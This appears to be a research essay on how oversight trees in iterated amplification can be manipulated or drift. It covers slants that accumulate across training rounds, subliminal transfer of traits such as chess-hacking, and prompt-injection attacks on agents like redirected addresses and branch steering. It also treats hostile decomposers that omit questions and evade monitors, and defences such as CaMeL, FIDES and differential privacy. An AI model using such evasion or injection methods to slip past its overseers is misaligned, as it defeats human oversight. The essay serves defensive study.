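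They also conclude that existing oversight methods, including debate and iterated amplification, have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are connected. The problem is worst for a parent node that sees only its children's conclusions. If ten children each report "probably safe", their answers fit well within any input limit, but the parent cannot tell whether they rest on ten separate reasons or all on the same one.

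## Influence that builds up when the tree's answers become training data

A hospital that asks a tree about a pump uses the answer once, but in iterated amplification, developers also train the next model on that answer and thousands of others. The model can learn a slant from them that was too weak to change any single verdict, and the same model then answers the questions at every node of the next tree.

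### The loop and its checks

One round of the process goes as follows:

1. Copies of the current model answer questions at the nodes of many trees. The per-node input limit applies here, to what each copy reads.
2. Each tree combines its answers into a root answer. A reviewer or an automatic filter can compare this answer with its question and reject it if it looks wrong or hostile.
3. Developers pool the questions and answers that pass.
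4. They train the model on the pool. Each example changes the model's weights slightly, and changes in the same direction add up.
5. Copies of the new model fill the nodes, and the next round begins.

The checks in the first two steps apply to one item at a time, and neither limits the total influence of the pool. That influence adds up in the fourth step. Every node in the next tree is a copy of the trained model, so all of them acquire the slant at once, and a majority vote among them can't remove it.

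Suppose the trees review 10,000 closely balanced cases about medical devices. Neutral answers would favour the maker in half of them, but the model's answers favour the maker in 52%. Each answer is defensible, so a reviewer who reads it alone has no reason to reject it. Even an auditor who knew the neutral rate would need about 4,900 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the slant at the 5% significance level. The pool contains about twice that many, so an auditor who examined all of it would probably find the slant, and a model trained on the same answers can learn it.

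The effect over many rounds depends on how much of an existing slant survives training. A move from 50% to 52% is a shift of 0.08 in log-odds. If each round adds a new shift of that size, the share of close cases that favour the maker grows like this:

| Old slant that training passes on | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| All | 60% | 69% | 83% |
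| 120% | 64% | 89% | Over 99% |

Unless training weakens the slant each time, a slant that nobody could see in one answer eventually decides most close cases.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design:

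1. An instruction tells a *teacher* model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A *student*, which is the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

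The student often names the teacher's favourite animal. In one version, a student whose teacher preferred wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. A stricter filter would not have helped much, because every training item was a list of numbers.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, investigated what in the numbers carries the preference. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies, then made artificial lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. In small open models called Pythia, these lists produced 40–92% of the original effect. Much of the preference therefore lay in how often certain numbers appeared across thousands of lists, which nobody could learn from one list. In OLMo, another model family, the artificial lists produced only 5–36% of the effect,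 and earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of it, so where the signal lies seems to vary between models.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, passed on traits more worrying than a fondness for wolves. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the trait.

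In the chess experiment, the students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next words or word pieces, as well as from its text. In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues built, the model trains only on finished answers. So a closer comparison is an experiment in which Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, about half the gain of the teacher, which reached 95.2%. On a harder task, predicting the output of a random neural network, training on text alone passed on only the format of the answers.

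Nief and colleagues considered the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all its weights, so an add-on isn't always necessary. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on context. The wolf student's 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instruction that had accompanied its training data. An oversight tree would probably keep the context consistent, since its nodes are likely to work under the same standing instructions in every round.

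### Why copies of one model are especially exposed

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models built from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences also failed to pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Qwen students named cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred cats, and 1.2% afterward.

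*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that a bias changes the teacher's numbers in a way that depends on the teacher's internal structure. Only a student with the same structure connects that change to the same bias. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the biased teacher's replies contain a slight signal in favour of the trait, which accumulates as drift in the student.

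Tang and colleagues tested how much the two models must have in common. They ran thousands of trials with Pythia models and counted those in which the student favoured the target animal more than any student of an unbiased teacher did. The last column gives the median increase in the animal's probability in those trials.

| What teacher and student share | Trials above every control | Median increase |
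|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but it made the effect much stronger. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, a shared base did not consistently strengthen the effect, so switching to another base model might protect less in that case.

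Iterated amplification normally meets the condition fully. Copies of a model produce the answers, and the same model then trains on them, so teacher and student are at most one round apart. Christiano and colleagues' version is a partial exception, because a second model stands in for the human and writes the final answers. If that model has a different base, some of the signal may be lost. But Hubinger expected developers to drop the human role fairly early and let the model consult copies of itself. Every answer in the pool would then come from the model that trains on it.

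None of these experiments used an oversight tree, where the effect could be weaker or stronger. The researchers deliberately gave each teacher one strong bias, and the student saw only that teacher's data. In a tree, a parent combines several answers into a new one. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* notes that paraphrasing the teacher's data destroyed the signal in earlier work, so the parent's rewriting might also remove it. However, if the parent is a copy with the same bias, its wording might restore the signal. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

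The experiments also covered only one round of training. Dubiński and colleagues' student models always showed the trait less strongly than their teachers did, which suggests that a trait might fade over several rounds unless something renews it. A biased decomposer or an adversary who writes some of the documents in every round could renew it.

### Harmless facts that change a persona

Influence can also build up through the ordinary meaning of the answers. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described *weird generalisation*, in which narrow and harmless-looking training data changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) recounts one of the examples, in which a model trained on outdated bird names began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. Any one of these names is harmless,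 and a reviewer might at most correct it. But a 19th-century writer would have used all of them, and the model took on that persona.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, measured a similar effect. They wrote 200 economics questions and answered each one twice, once from a right-wing perspective and once from a left-wing one. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and they passed a moderation filter. They trained GPT-4.1 separately on each set of answers, then asked the trained models about other subjects.

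The models' answers on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning shifted in the direction of their training. Their answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Graham and colleagues also asked eight open questions that called for opinions about particular groups of people. None of the original model's answers were extreme, compared with 28% of the right-trained model's.

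Training had a much larger effect than reading. When Graham and colleagues showed the original model five of the examples as a guide, its answers on economics moved most of the way towards those of the trained model, but the right-leaning examples had little effect on its answers on other subjects. This matters for oversight trees because a per-node input limit controls only what a model reads while answering. The same model may later train on thousands of answers, including many that no copy was allowed to read together.

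The slant can be unintentional. Fifty pieces of workplace advice, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved the model about 90% as far to the left as the left-leaning economics answers did. Ye and colleagues also mention that data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, more dishonest.

Diluting the data helps only partly. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general-purpose data, the left-trained model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten categories they tested, while the right-trained model still differed in only two. Clarke and colleagues reported in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026) that adding clean data can sometimes make harmful data more effective. In a stress test Anthropic published in October 2026, training data that had passed a safety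 screen still misaligned a small model.

These studies show that checking items separately can miss an effect of the whole set, but not that an oversight tree would produce such a set. Their data covered narrow subjects. A tree's answers might cover thousands, and their slants might partly cancel unless something like a biased decomposer pushed them in the same direction.

### A habit that grew across several models

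A quirk has already grown over successive versions of a commercial model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began to mention goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A single mention was harmless, and the overall rate did not alarm the company at that point.

The habit continued to grow, and OpenAI traced it to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A reward meant to encourage playful language had given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The habit then spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI described a loop in which rewarded answers contained the quirk, the model produced it more often, and some of its output became training data for further models.

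OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. Its training data contained many examples of the words.

This case is closer to iterated amplification than a single round of training on number lists is, but the reward kept reinforcing the same habit, and OpenAI did not separate its effect from the effect of reusing the model's output. A slight preference for device makers would also be harder to detect than goblins, which are easy to count, because no single word reveals it. Investigators would have to suspect the preference before they could look for it.

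### Inspecting several rounds together

If each round looks harmless, an overseer could examine several rounds at once. Hubinger, who posted *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019) as evhub, suggested this in a discussion of Christiano's ideas about designing rewards. A critic had pointed out that a model can attack the overseer without intending to. Training might favour an unrelated line of thought because it happens to exploit a flaw in how the overseer evaluates answers, and an overseer looking for hostile intentions would then find none.

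Hubinger replied that such an attack would take some minimum number of training rounds, r, to develop. Suppose r is 6 and developers trust model 10. An attack that starts after model 10 can't be complete before model 16. A tree built from copies of model 10 can therefore inspect models 11 to 15 together for an attack in progress. If it finds one, the developers go back to the point just before it started and retrain in a way that avoids it.

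Looking at several rounds together can make a gradual change much easier to see. In the medical device example, one round moves the answers from 50% to 52%, a change that takes about 4,900 answers to detect. If training preserves the slant, five rounds move them to 60%, which takes about 200 answers to detect.

The proposal depends on knowing r, and Hubinger gave no way to measure it. If developers believe r is 6 but it is really 3, an attack could be complete in model 13, and two more models would inherit it before the inspection. A gradual slant may have no natural r, because it is never "complete" and the number of rounds depends on how much slant the developers consider harmful.

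The critic found it odd that a slower attack, which ought to be easier to stop, would require a longer inspection. Hubinger answered that instead of inspecting every model, the overseer could check the middle of the sequence, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About ten checks would be enough for 1,000 models. But this works only if each check is reliable, and a slow drift may have no clear point at which a good model becomes a bad one.

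Whether an inspection catches the slant also depends on which model serves as the baseline. If the tree built from model 10 accepts the shift from 50% to 60%, the next inspection might use a tree built from model 15, which has the slant itself and may treat 60% as normal. Four such inspections could each approve a modest change while the share rose to 83%. Developers could compare every new model with model 10, but a tree built from an old model may eventually be too weak to analyze the new ones.

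Hubinger accepted that the inspector must not be too easy to exploit, but argued that it need not understand everything, because developers can retrain any model that leaves it uncertain. Hubinger also expected many attacks to rely on something the model knows and its overseer doesn't, and thought a tree of copies should know whatever one copy knows. The critic replied that ruling out one kind of attack isn't enough, and asked what looking for "any attacks" would involve. Hubinger called this the hard part and a very open question.

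Ye and colleagues provide some evidence on how well inspectors can judge training data when they see it as a set. They tested machine learning researchers on 64 datasets with known side effects, using a task with two possible answers, so guesses would be right half the time. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and a leading AI model in 86%. If both guessed whenever they didn't know, the researchers recognised the side effect about 26% of the time and the model about 72%. Larger models were not reliably better. The datasets came from a search for side effects that are hard to predict, so ordinary data might be easier to judge. But someone inspecting a tree's answers would have to think of the possible side effects without being given two options.

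Hubinger also assumed that models change gradually, so that some earlier model, with the help of its copies, can always oversee the current one. The critic doubted this would remain true, because a future training method might detect where a series of small changes was leading and make the whole change at once. The critic also worried about the earliest rounds, when the overseer is a tree of weak models. Hubinger expected people to do more of the work at that stage, using tools that show what is happening inside a simple model.

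## Defences that cover the whole tree

Limiting each node's input to ten words does not address a question that nobody asks or a slant that every node shares. A defence against these problems has to apply to the whole tree. It might cap each source's influence, record where answers come from, make the tree harder to predict, or have someone review many nodes together.

### A limit on total influence

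An overseer could cap how much any one source can change the root answer, no matter how many nodes its material passes through. *Differential privacy* offers a precise way to state such a cap. Statisticians use it to publish facts about a group while revealing little about any one member, by adding random noise to the results.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use the standard definition. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that differ in one record. A procedure M is *ε-differentially private* if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

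P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

The smaller ε is, the less any one record can affect the result. With ε = 0.1, changing one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. For example, a probability of 50% can rise to at most about 55%.

The guarantee weakens with every answer. Suppose someone publishes 100 answers calculated from the same records, each with ε = 0.1. Changing one record can multiply the probability of a particular series of answers by 1.105 for each answer, or by e^10 (about 22,000) for all 100. Together the answers have ε = 10, which guarantees almost nothing. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total ε to a budget that the designer divides among the parts of a system. To keep the total at 1, each of the 100 answers could have an ε of only 0.01.

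An oversight tree could have a budget of this kind for its root answer. Suppose replacing everything one source contributes changes the probability of any root answer by a factor of at most e^ε. Replacing k sources one after another then changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε), which limits how much a coalition of k sources can influence the answer. Ma and colleagues proved the equivalent bound for machine learning, where the attacker changes k training examples.

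Suppose the tree approves an unsafe pump 1% of the time when every source is honest:

| Dishonest sources | Highest chance of approval if ε = 0.1 | If ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 2.7% |

The bound holds whatever the coalition does. The overseer does not need to know whether its members are giving false answers in well-chosen positions, slanting every answer slightly or sending each other hidden signals.

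But the cap also limits true evidence. Suppose one page of the file shows that the pump drifts when its battery runs low. A useful review might approve the pump 99% of the time without this page and 1% of the time with it. That is a factor of 99, so ε must be at least ln 99, or about 4.6. A tree that held every page to an ε of 0.1 would have to ignore most of what this page shows. *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) describes a similar problem in statistics, where the method loses too much accuracy unless the results hardly depend on any single record. The method suits safety reviews poorly because a single fault can decide the outcome.

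The hospital could cap only the influence that favours approval and let any source raise the alarm, but any source could then block a safe pump.

The noise also greatly increases the number of answers the overseer needs. To guarantee ε = 0.1 for a yes-or-no answer however the node reasons, the overseer could reverse the answer at random 47.5% of the time. Even a perfect node would then appear to be right only 52.5% of the time, and the overseer would have to take the majority of about 1,100 such answers to be right 95% of the time. If all 1,100 depended on the same page, that page's total ε could reach 110. Nobody knows how to guarantee so small an ε for a language model without the noise. In the experiments on wording, a leading question alone moved every model by at least 0.3 in log-odds.

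Differential privacy also assumes several things that an oversight tree lacks:

- A clear list of sources. The maker wrote much of the pump's file. If the budget treats each page as a separate source with ε = 0.01, then 1,000 pages give the maker a total of 10.
- A procedure that stops consulting the data. Wang (2026), in *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP*, restates the rule that later calculations on a private result keep its guarantee. This covers calculations that use only the result. Nodes in a tree keep going back to the file, and each visit uses more of the budget.
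- A limit on the number of attackers. Wang's own defence needs an upper bound on how many participants are corrupt, and someone has to supply that number.
- An honest procedure. The definition limits the influence of the records, while the decomposer is part of M. A tree that approved every pump without reading anything would have an ε of zero.

Differential privacy fits distillation most closely, where the sources are training examples and developers can add the noise during training. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the guarantee for groups of records also covers attacks that insert several training examples. In the earlier example of medical device reviews, the slant changed 200 of 10,000 answers. With ε = 0.01 for each answer, those 200 could make an outcome at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee gives no protection because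 the factor is e^20, about 485 million.

Ma and colleagues also attacked models trained this way. The attacks worked once they could change enough examples, but they did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Real protection may therefore be better than the bound suggests, unless someone designs a stronger attack.

### Tracking where answers come from

An overseer who wants to cap the maker's influence has to know which answers depend on the maker's text. Developers of AI agents have built tools for a similar purpose, because an agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions hidden in them (*prompt injection*).

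Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a defence he proposed in 2023 that uses two models. A planning model reads the user's request and decides what to do, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but can't use any tools. The planner refers to the quarantined model's results by name, as in "show the user summary 1".

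This arrangement has a flaw. If the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, the planner might have the quarantined model look up Bob's address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address with their own. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with this by tracking where each value comes from:

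1. The planner reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model wherever the plan needs something from untrusted text.
3. Every value carries a tag that records its origin, and anything calculated from it inherits the tag.
4. Before a sensitive action, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of rules. It might refuse to send a document to an address that came from an untrusted file.

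FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner choose one step at a time but hides untrusted results from it. When the planner needs to know something about a hidden result, it can ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer lets the hidden text influence the planner by only one bit, however hostile the text is.

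A decomposer that worked like CaMeL's planner would write every question about the pump before any node opened the maker's file. The manual's entry for code 7 could still give an incomplete answer, but it couldn't add or remove a question. To follow up on surprises, the decomposer would need to include branches in the plan, such as "if the manual mentions the battery, ask which reports involve battery power". The maker's text would then determine which of these branches were followed. Ten yes-or-no branches allow 1,024 routes through the plan, far fewer than the roughly one million that ten freely worded answers could lead to in the earlier example.

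Tags can also help a parent that sees only its children's conclusions. In one version that Costa and colleagues describe, each tag lists everyone who could have written a value, and combining two values merges their lists. If ten children report "probably safe" and all ten tags list only the maker, the parent can tell that it doesn't have ten independent sources. Tags can't reveal that ten answers rest on the same mistaken theory, or that the models behind them share a bias.

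### What tracking has achieved so far

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and leaves out apparent attack successes that Costa and colleagues found to be harmless or miscounted. The last column is the average across the four settings when there was no attack.

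| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 152 | 84% |
| Basic agent with tags and rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 50% |

The rules stopped every attack but greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. Hiding untrusted text recovered some of that loss. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

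*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of tasks without its rules, and 37.5% with them. With the rules on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished. The paper also introduces an agent whose planner can declare in advance that it will accept certain untrusted data. With its protections always on, this agent completed 65–75% of tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

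Both failures involved the same task. The user told the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, and the attacker replaced the file's contents. According to Garby and colleagues, four separately built systems ran into cases that tracking can't settle, which suggests a limit of the method rather than a flaw in one design. The manual entry for code 7 is one such case. One question in the tree is what the manual advises, and a node reports that advice correctly.

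Most of these tests used fixed attacks, while a real attacker would adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small test of one defence that operates outside the model. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the original attack. In earlier work on defences that rely on the model itself to resist hostile text, adaptive attacks raised success rates from near zero to over 90%.

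Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because there is more to foresee. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents. An average plan needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan went unused. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models and processed 1.88 times as much text. A version based on FIDES processed 29.6 times as much, because it consulted the planner again at every step.

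Foerster and colleagues also identified a weakness they call *branch steering*. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can mislead the model that looks at the screen so that the program takes a branch the attacker prefers. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent followed its standard routine for closing such notices. A review of a complicated device would also need many branches, and the maker could steer any that depend on text the maker wrote.

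### Where tracking breaks down

Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL that matters when a question is never asked. When a program changes a value because of a secret, CaMeL marks the value as secret. But if the secret causes the program to *skip* a change, the value keeps its old tag, even though anyone who reads it can infer the secret. Similarly, the selective manual entry causes the tree to skip the question about battery power, so there is no answer to tag.

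An overseer could tag decisions as well as answers. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai (2026) argues that tracking has to follow rephrased text, effects on decisions and what an agent remembers between sessions. In 400 test scenarios, Cai's tool found substantially more of these connections than a FIDES-style system. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such tools, also concludes that text can influence an agent in unsafe ways even when the content looks harmless.

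However, when questions are chosen as the tree grows, thorough tracking soon tags everything. Once the maker's text has affected one choice of question, every later answer on that branch depends partly on the maker. Rejecting tagged answers would then mean rejecting the whole branch, while accepting them would offer no protection.

The overseer would do better to measure how much influence each source has had, as FIDES does when it treats a yes-or-no answer as one bit. But bits add up, just as ε does. Garby and colleagues pointed out that CaMeL may retry a failed task, and that each attempt can reveal one bit by showing whether the rules blocked it. An attacker who could cause enough retries could learn an entire secret.

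*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids measuring influence by comparing an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it reveals nothing to attackers that the reference agent wouldn't. Dongol proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent meets this standard if it permanently loses every tool an injected instruction could use as soon as it reads untrusted text. An agent restricted this way couldn't do a job that requires replying to an email after reading it.

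The proofs concern leaks of private data, but the same comparison is useful for oversight. A tree with only honest answers would also follow the code 7 entry, so by this standard the maker has not attacked the tree, even though the verdict is wrong.

Willison notes that users have to write and maintain the rules, and that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve everything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's Python-like language makes its plans hard to check before they run.

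All these systems also trust the planner. A hostile decomposer could leave out questions about the battery without reading anything the maker wrote, and the questions it did ask would still be tagged "trusted". Tracking therefore helps mainly against manipulation by people who write the documents. It can also help against manipulation by answering components if each answer is labelled with the component that gave it, because the overseer can then see how much of a verdict depends on any one component.

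### Randomness and repeated decomposition

An attacker who can predict the tree can prepare for it, which is why Christiano wanted nodes to behave somewhat randomly.

Suppose a certain five-word phrase makes a node fail, and an attacker tries to get other nodes to assemble it. If those nodes choose each word at random from four equally good options, the phrase appears on average once in 1,024 attempts. If three separate runs vote on the answer, the attack has to work in at least two of them, which happens about three times in a million. Christiano accepted that randomness could not protect a node that fails on a common phrase.

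This works because the attacker needs exact words. But the maker only needs the tree to follow up on handling instead of the battery, and "check line for kinks" still suggests handling however a node rephrases it. In the earlier example, steering two questions in this way succeeded 49% of the time. A majority vote over five independent runs would only lower that to 48%.

Treating any disagreement between the runs as a warning would help more. The maker would then go undetected only by succeeding in all five runs, which happens 2.8% of the time. However, an attack that works in 90% of runs would still go undetected 59% of the time. Honest runs would also sometimes disagree, causing false alarms.

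The overseer can also choose components at random. In the majority tree, random assignment removed the adversary's advantage of choosing positions, and the same method works for decomposers. If 10% of the available decomposers are hostile and the overseer draws one at random to write the main questions, it will be hostile 10% of the time.

The overseer could lower that figure by having several decomposers split the question separately and then comparing their lists. The benefit depends heavily on how the overseer combines the lists. Suppose each honest decomposer has a 30% chance of including a test on low battery. If five work independently, at least one includes it 83% of the time. If the overseer keeps only questions that a majority included, the test stays in the tree 16% of the time. Keeping every question takes longer, but it prevents a hostile decomposer from removing what the others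 have added.

The 83% depends on the decomposers having different blind spots. The next table keeps each decomposer's chance at 30% and changes only how much their blind spots overlap.

| How the decomposers relate | One decomposer | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| All miss the test in half of reviews, and are independent in the rest | 30% | 49% | 50% |
| Either all include the test or none does | 30% | 30% | 30% |

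Repetition achieves nothing in the last row. It would also fail against hostile copies that all follow the same rule. Five decomposers that slant their questions the same way have the same average slant as one. Worse, an overseer who sees twenty matching lists may become more confident that nothing is missing.

Foerster and colleagues found that three of the nine planning models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini, wrote very similar plans each time, so further attempts rarely succeeded where earlier ones had failed. Repetition still helped overall. On one set of 60 tasks, the agent succeeded on 42% at the first attempt and on 65% within five. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded on 93% within five.

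Foerster and colleagues also tried having an independent model check what the first one reported from the screen. Images designed to mislead the first model also got past the second, even when the researchers accepted many false alarms to make the check stricter.

Different models often share mistakes, so the overseer may get more variety by giving decomposers different material than by using different models. One decomposer might see only the incident reports, another the list of the pump's parts, and a third the standard tests for such devices. The decomposer with the parts list would see the battery listed and have a reason to ask what happens when it runs down.

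When honest decompositions lead to different verdicts, voting may hide the fact that the verdict depends on how the question is asked. The three judges approved the pump's parts but rejected the pump, so two reasonable ways of asking gave opposite results. A tree that included both could show this dependence in its output.

### The dilemma of an overseer who sees everything

None of these defences reveals that all 100 pump tests took place on mains power unless someone has already thought to ask about it. An overseer who looked at the nodes together might notice this.

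An overseer who reads enough to see a pattern can also be manipulated by it. Splitting the maker's file kept any one judge from reading a long argument, but an overseer who reads everything reads the whole argument. Convincing this one reader might also be enough to get the whole tree approved.

The overseer could instead be another tree, with its own small questions. Somebody has to choose those questions, and a decomposer that failed to ask about the battery in the review may also fail to ask about it in the inspection. An adversary can also slant the second set of questions or steer them through the answers. A third tree that inspects the second would face the same problems, and so would the trees Hubinger wanted to use to inspect several rounds of training together.

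### Can a tree check a solution safely?

Christiano encountered the dilemma when discussing creative problem-solving. People sometimes solve a problem in a flash of insight that they can't split into steps. A tree could compensate by searching a huge number of possible solutions and keeping the best, but the search might turn up a "solution" that works by manipulating whoever evaluates it. Christiano therefore thought the most interesting security question was whether evaluating a solution could itself be split into questions for low-bandwidth overseers.

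He saw a reason to think the regress might end. If a proposed solution contains a hidden process working against the tree, that process has to do some reasoning of its own. An evaluator only needs to follow that reasoning, which should be easier than the search that produced the solution. Each check would then involve easier tasks than the one before.

This argument works less well for an omission. The misleading pump review contains no hidden reasoning for an evaluator to follow. A hostile decomposer would have worked out what to omit outside the review, and an honest one may have overlooked the battery.

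A critic in the same discussion thought the scheme only moved the difficulty. When a tree searches for good moves in a game, the result depends on the search method and on how the tree scores positions. Each node's intentions hardly matter as long as it does its job. Making the overall strategy trustworthy therefore seemed to the critic as hard as building a trustworthy AI in the first place. Christiano agreed that the scheme reduces finding a good solution to evaluating one securely, and regarded the rest as an open question.

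### Separating the search from the verdict

One way out of the dilemma is to have an untrusted model read the whole tree. Because that model may be manipulated or hostile, it takes no part in deciding the verdict and can only suggest what to check. It might report, "Nobody asked about dosing on a low battery." A node can safely read those eight words, and the question can then be added to the tree.

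An opposing debater could do this job if the developers reward it for each gap it finds. Showing that something is missing can be much easier than showing that nothing is, because one good question is enough, but the debater has to think of that question. If neither side knows where the flaw is, the overseer needs something like prover-estimator debate, which lets one side express doubt without pointing to the error.

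The debater could also hide a serious problem among trivial ones. If it raises 200 objections, only one of them serious, and the overseer has time to check 20 at random, the overseer has a 10% chance of checking the serious one. The developers could penalise the debater for objections that turn out to be baseless, though this might discourage it from raising doubts it can't yet prove.

Restricting the reader's output makes it safer still. The reader could answer with only a node number, such as "node 412", which carries about 10 bits in a tree of 1,000 nodes. Choosing a question from a standard list of 1,000 also takes about 10 bits. Even a fully corrupted reader could then only raise a false alarm or stay silent. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary check. Silence leaves the overseer no worse off than having no reader, provided nobody treats it as evidence of safety. An overseer who does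 will approve the pump with more confidence after the maker's text has persuaded the reader to stay silent.

### Inspectors who see structure but not wording

An inspector can also look for patterns without reading any sentences. For the pump, a program might list how many questions each branch contains, which answers led to which questions, and who wrote the source pages. If nodes also record the conditions of each test, the list would include "mains power: 100, battery power: 0". The maker can't write a threat or a clever argument into a table of counts, and an engineer might notice the missing battery tests at once.

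The table's twenty counts, each between 0 and 99, can still carry about 133 bits of information, well above the 27 bits of the strictest overseer. But the designers choose the categories, so an adversary controls only the numbers.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a monitor that borrows a similar division of labour from CaMeL. One part reads the untrusted text, and another decides whether something is wrong. The benchmark's main comparison did not include this monitor, so it is unclear how well it works. The paper also distinguishes attacks that give an agent a different task from attacks that feed it false answers while it carries on with the right one. An inspector who sees only structure is much more likely to catch the first kind, because false answers can leave the structure unchanged.

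This inspector works only if someone decides that power source is worth recording, which takes the same knowledge of pumps that the decomposer lacked. Some node also has to read each page to fill in the table, and a hostile or confused node can enter "battery" where the page says "mains". Slanted wording would not appear in the table.

An inspector who does need to read the records can compromise by reading a random sample. Suppose the inspector reads ten of the 100 test records, chosen at random so that the maker can't control which ones are read. If half of the tests had used battery power, the chance of drawing ten mains tests would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the sample alone would show that something is unusual. But a sample reveals only patterns that are common and strong. If one record were false, the sample would include it only 10% of the time, and ten answers are far too few to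 show that slanted wording has raised the share of "yes" from 50% to 54%.

### Manipulation that survives every review

Christiano also considered having the tree review its own reasoning. A node might conclude that a claim follows from two premises, and other nodes would then examine a record of that step in which pointers replace the original text. An argument that persuades through its style should look weaker in such a record. Further nodes could examine the review itself.

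He worried that a wrong argument might stay convincing at every level. No amount of further review would then expose it, and security amplification would stop making progress. But he struggled to think of a plausible example, and he wondered on what grounds anyone could call an argument unreasonable if it survived so much careful checking.

The misleading pump review is nearly an example. Its steps are all valid, and a record of them would look valid too, because a low battery appears in neither the review nor the record. A reviewer can find the problem only with outside information, such as knowledge of how pumps fail or the result of a test that nobody asked the maker to run.

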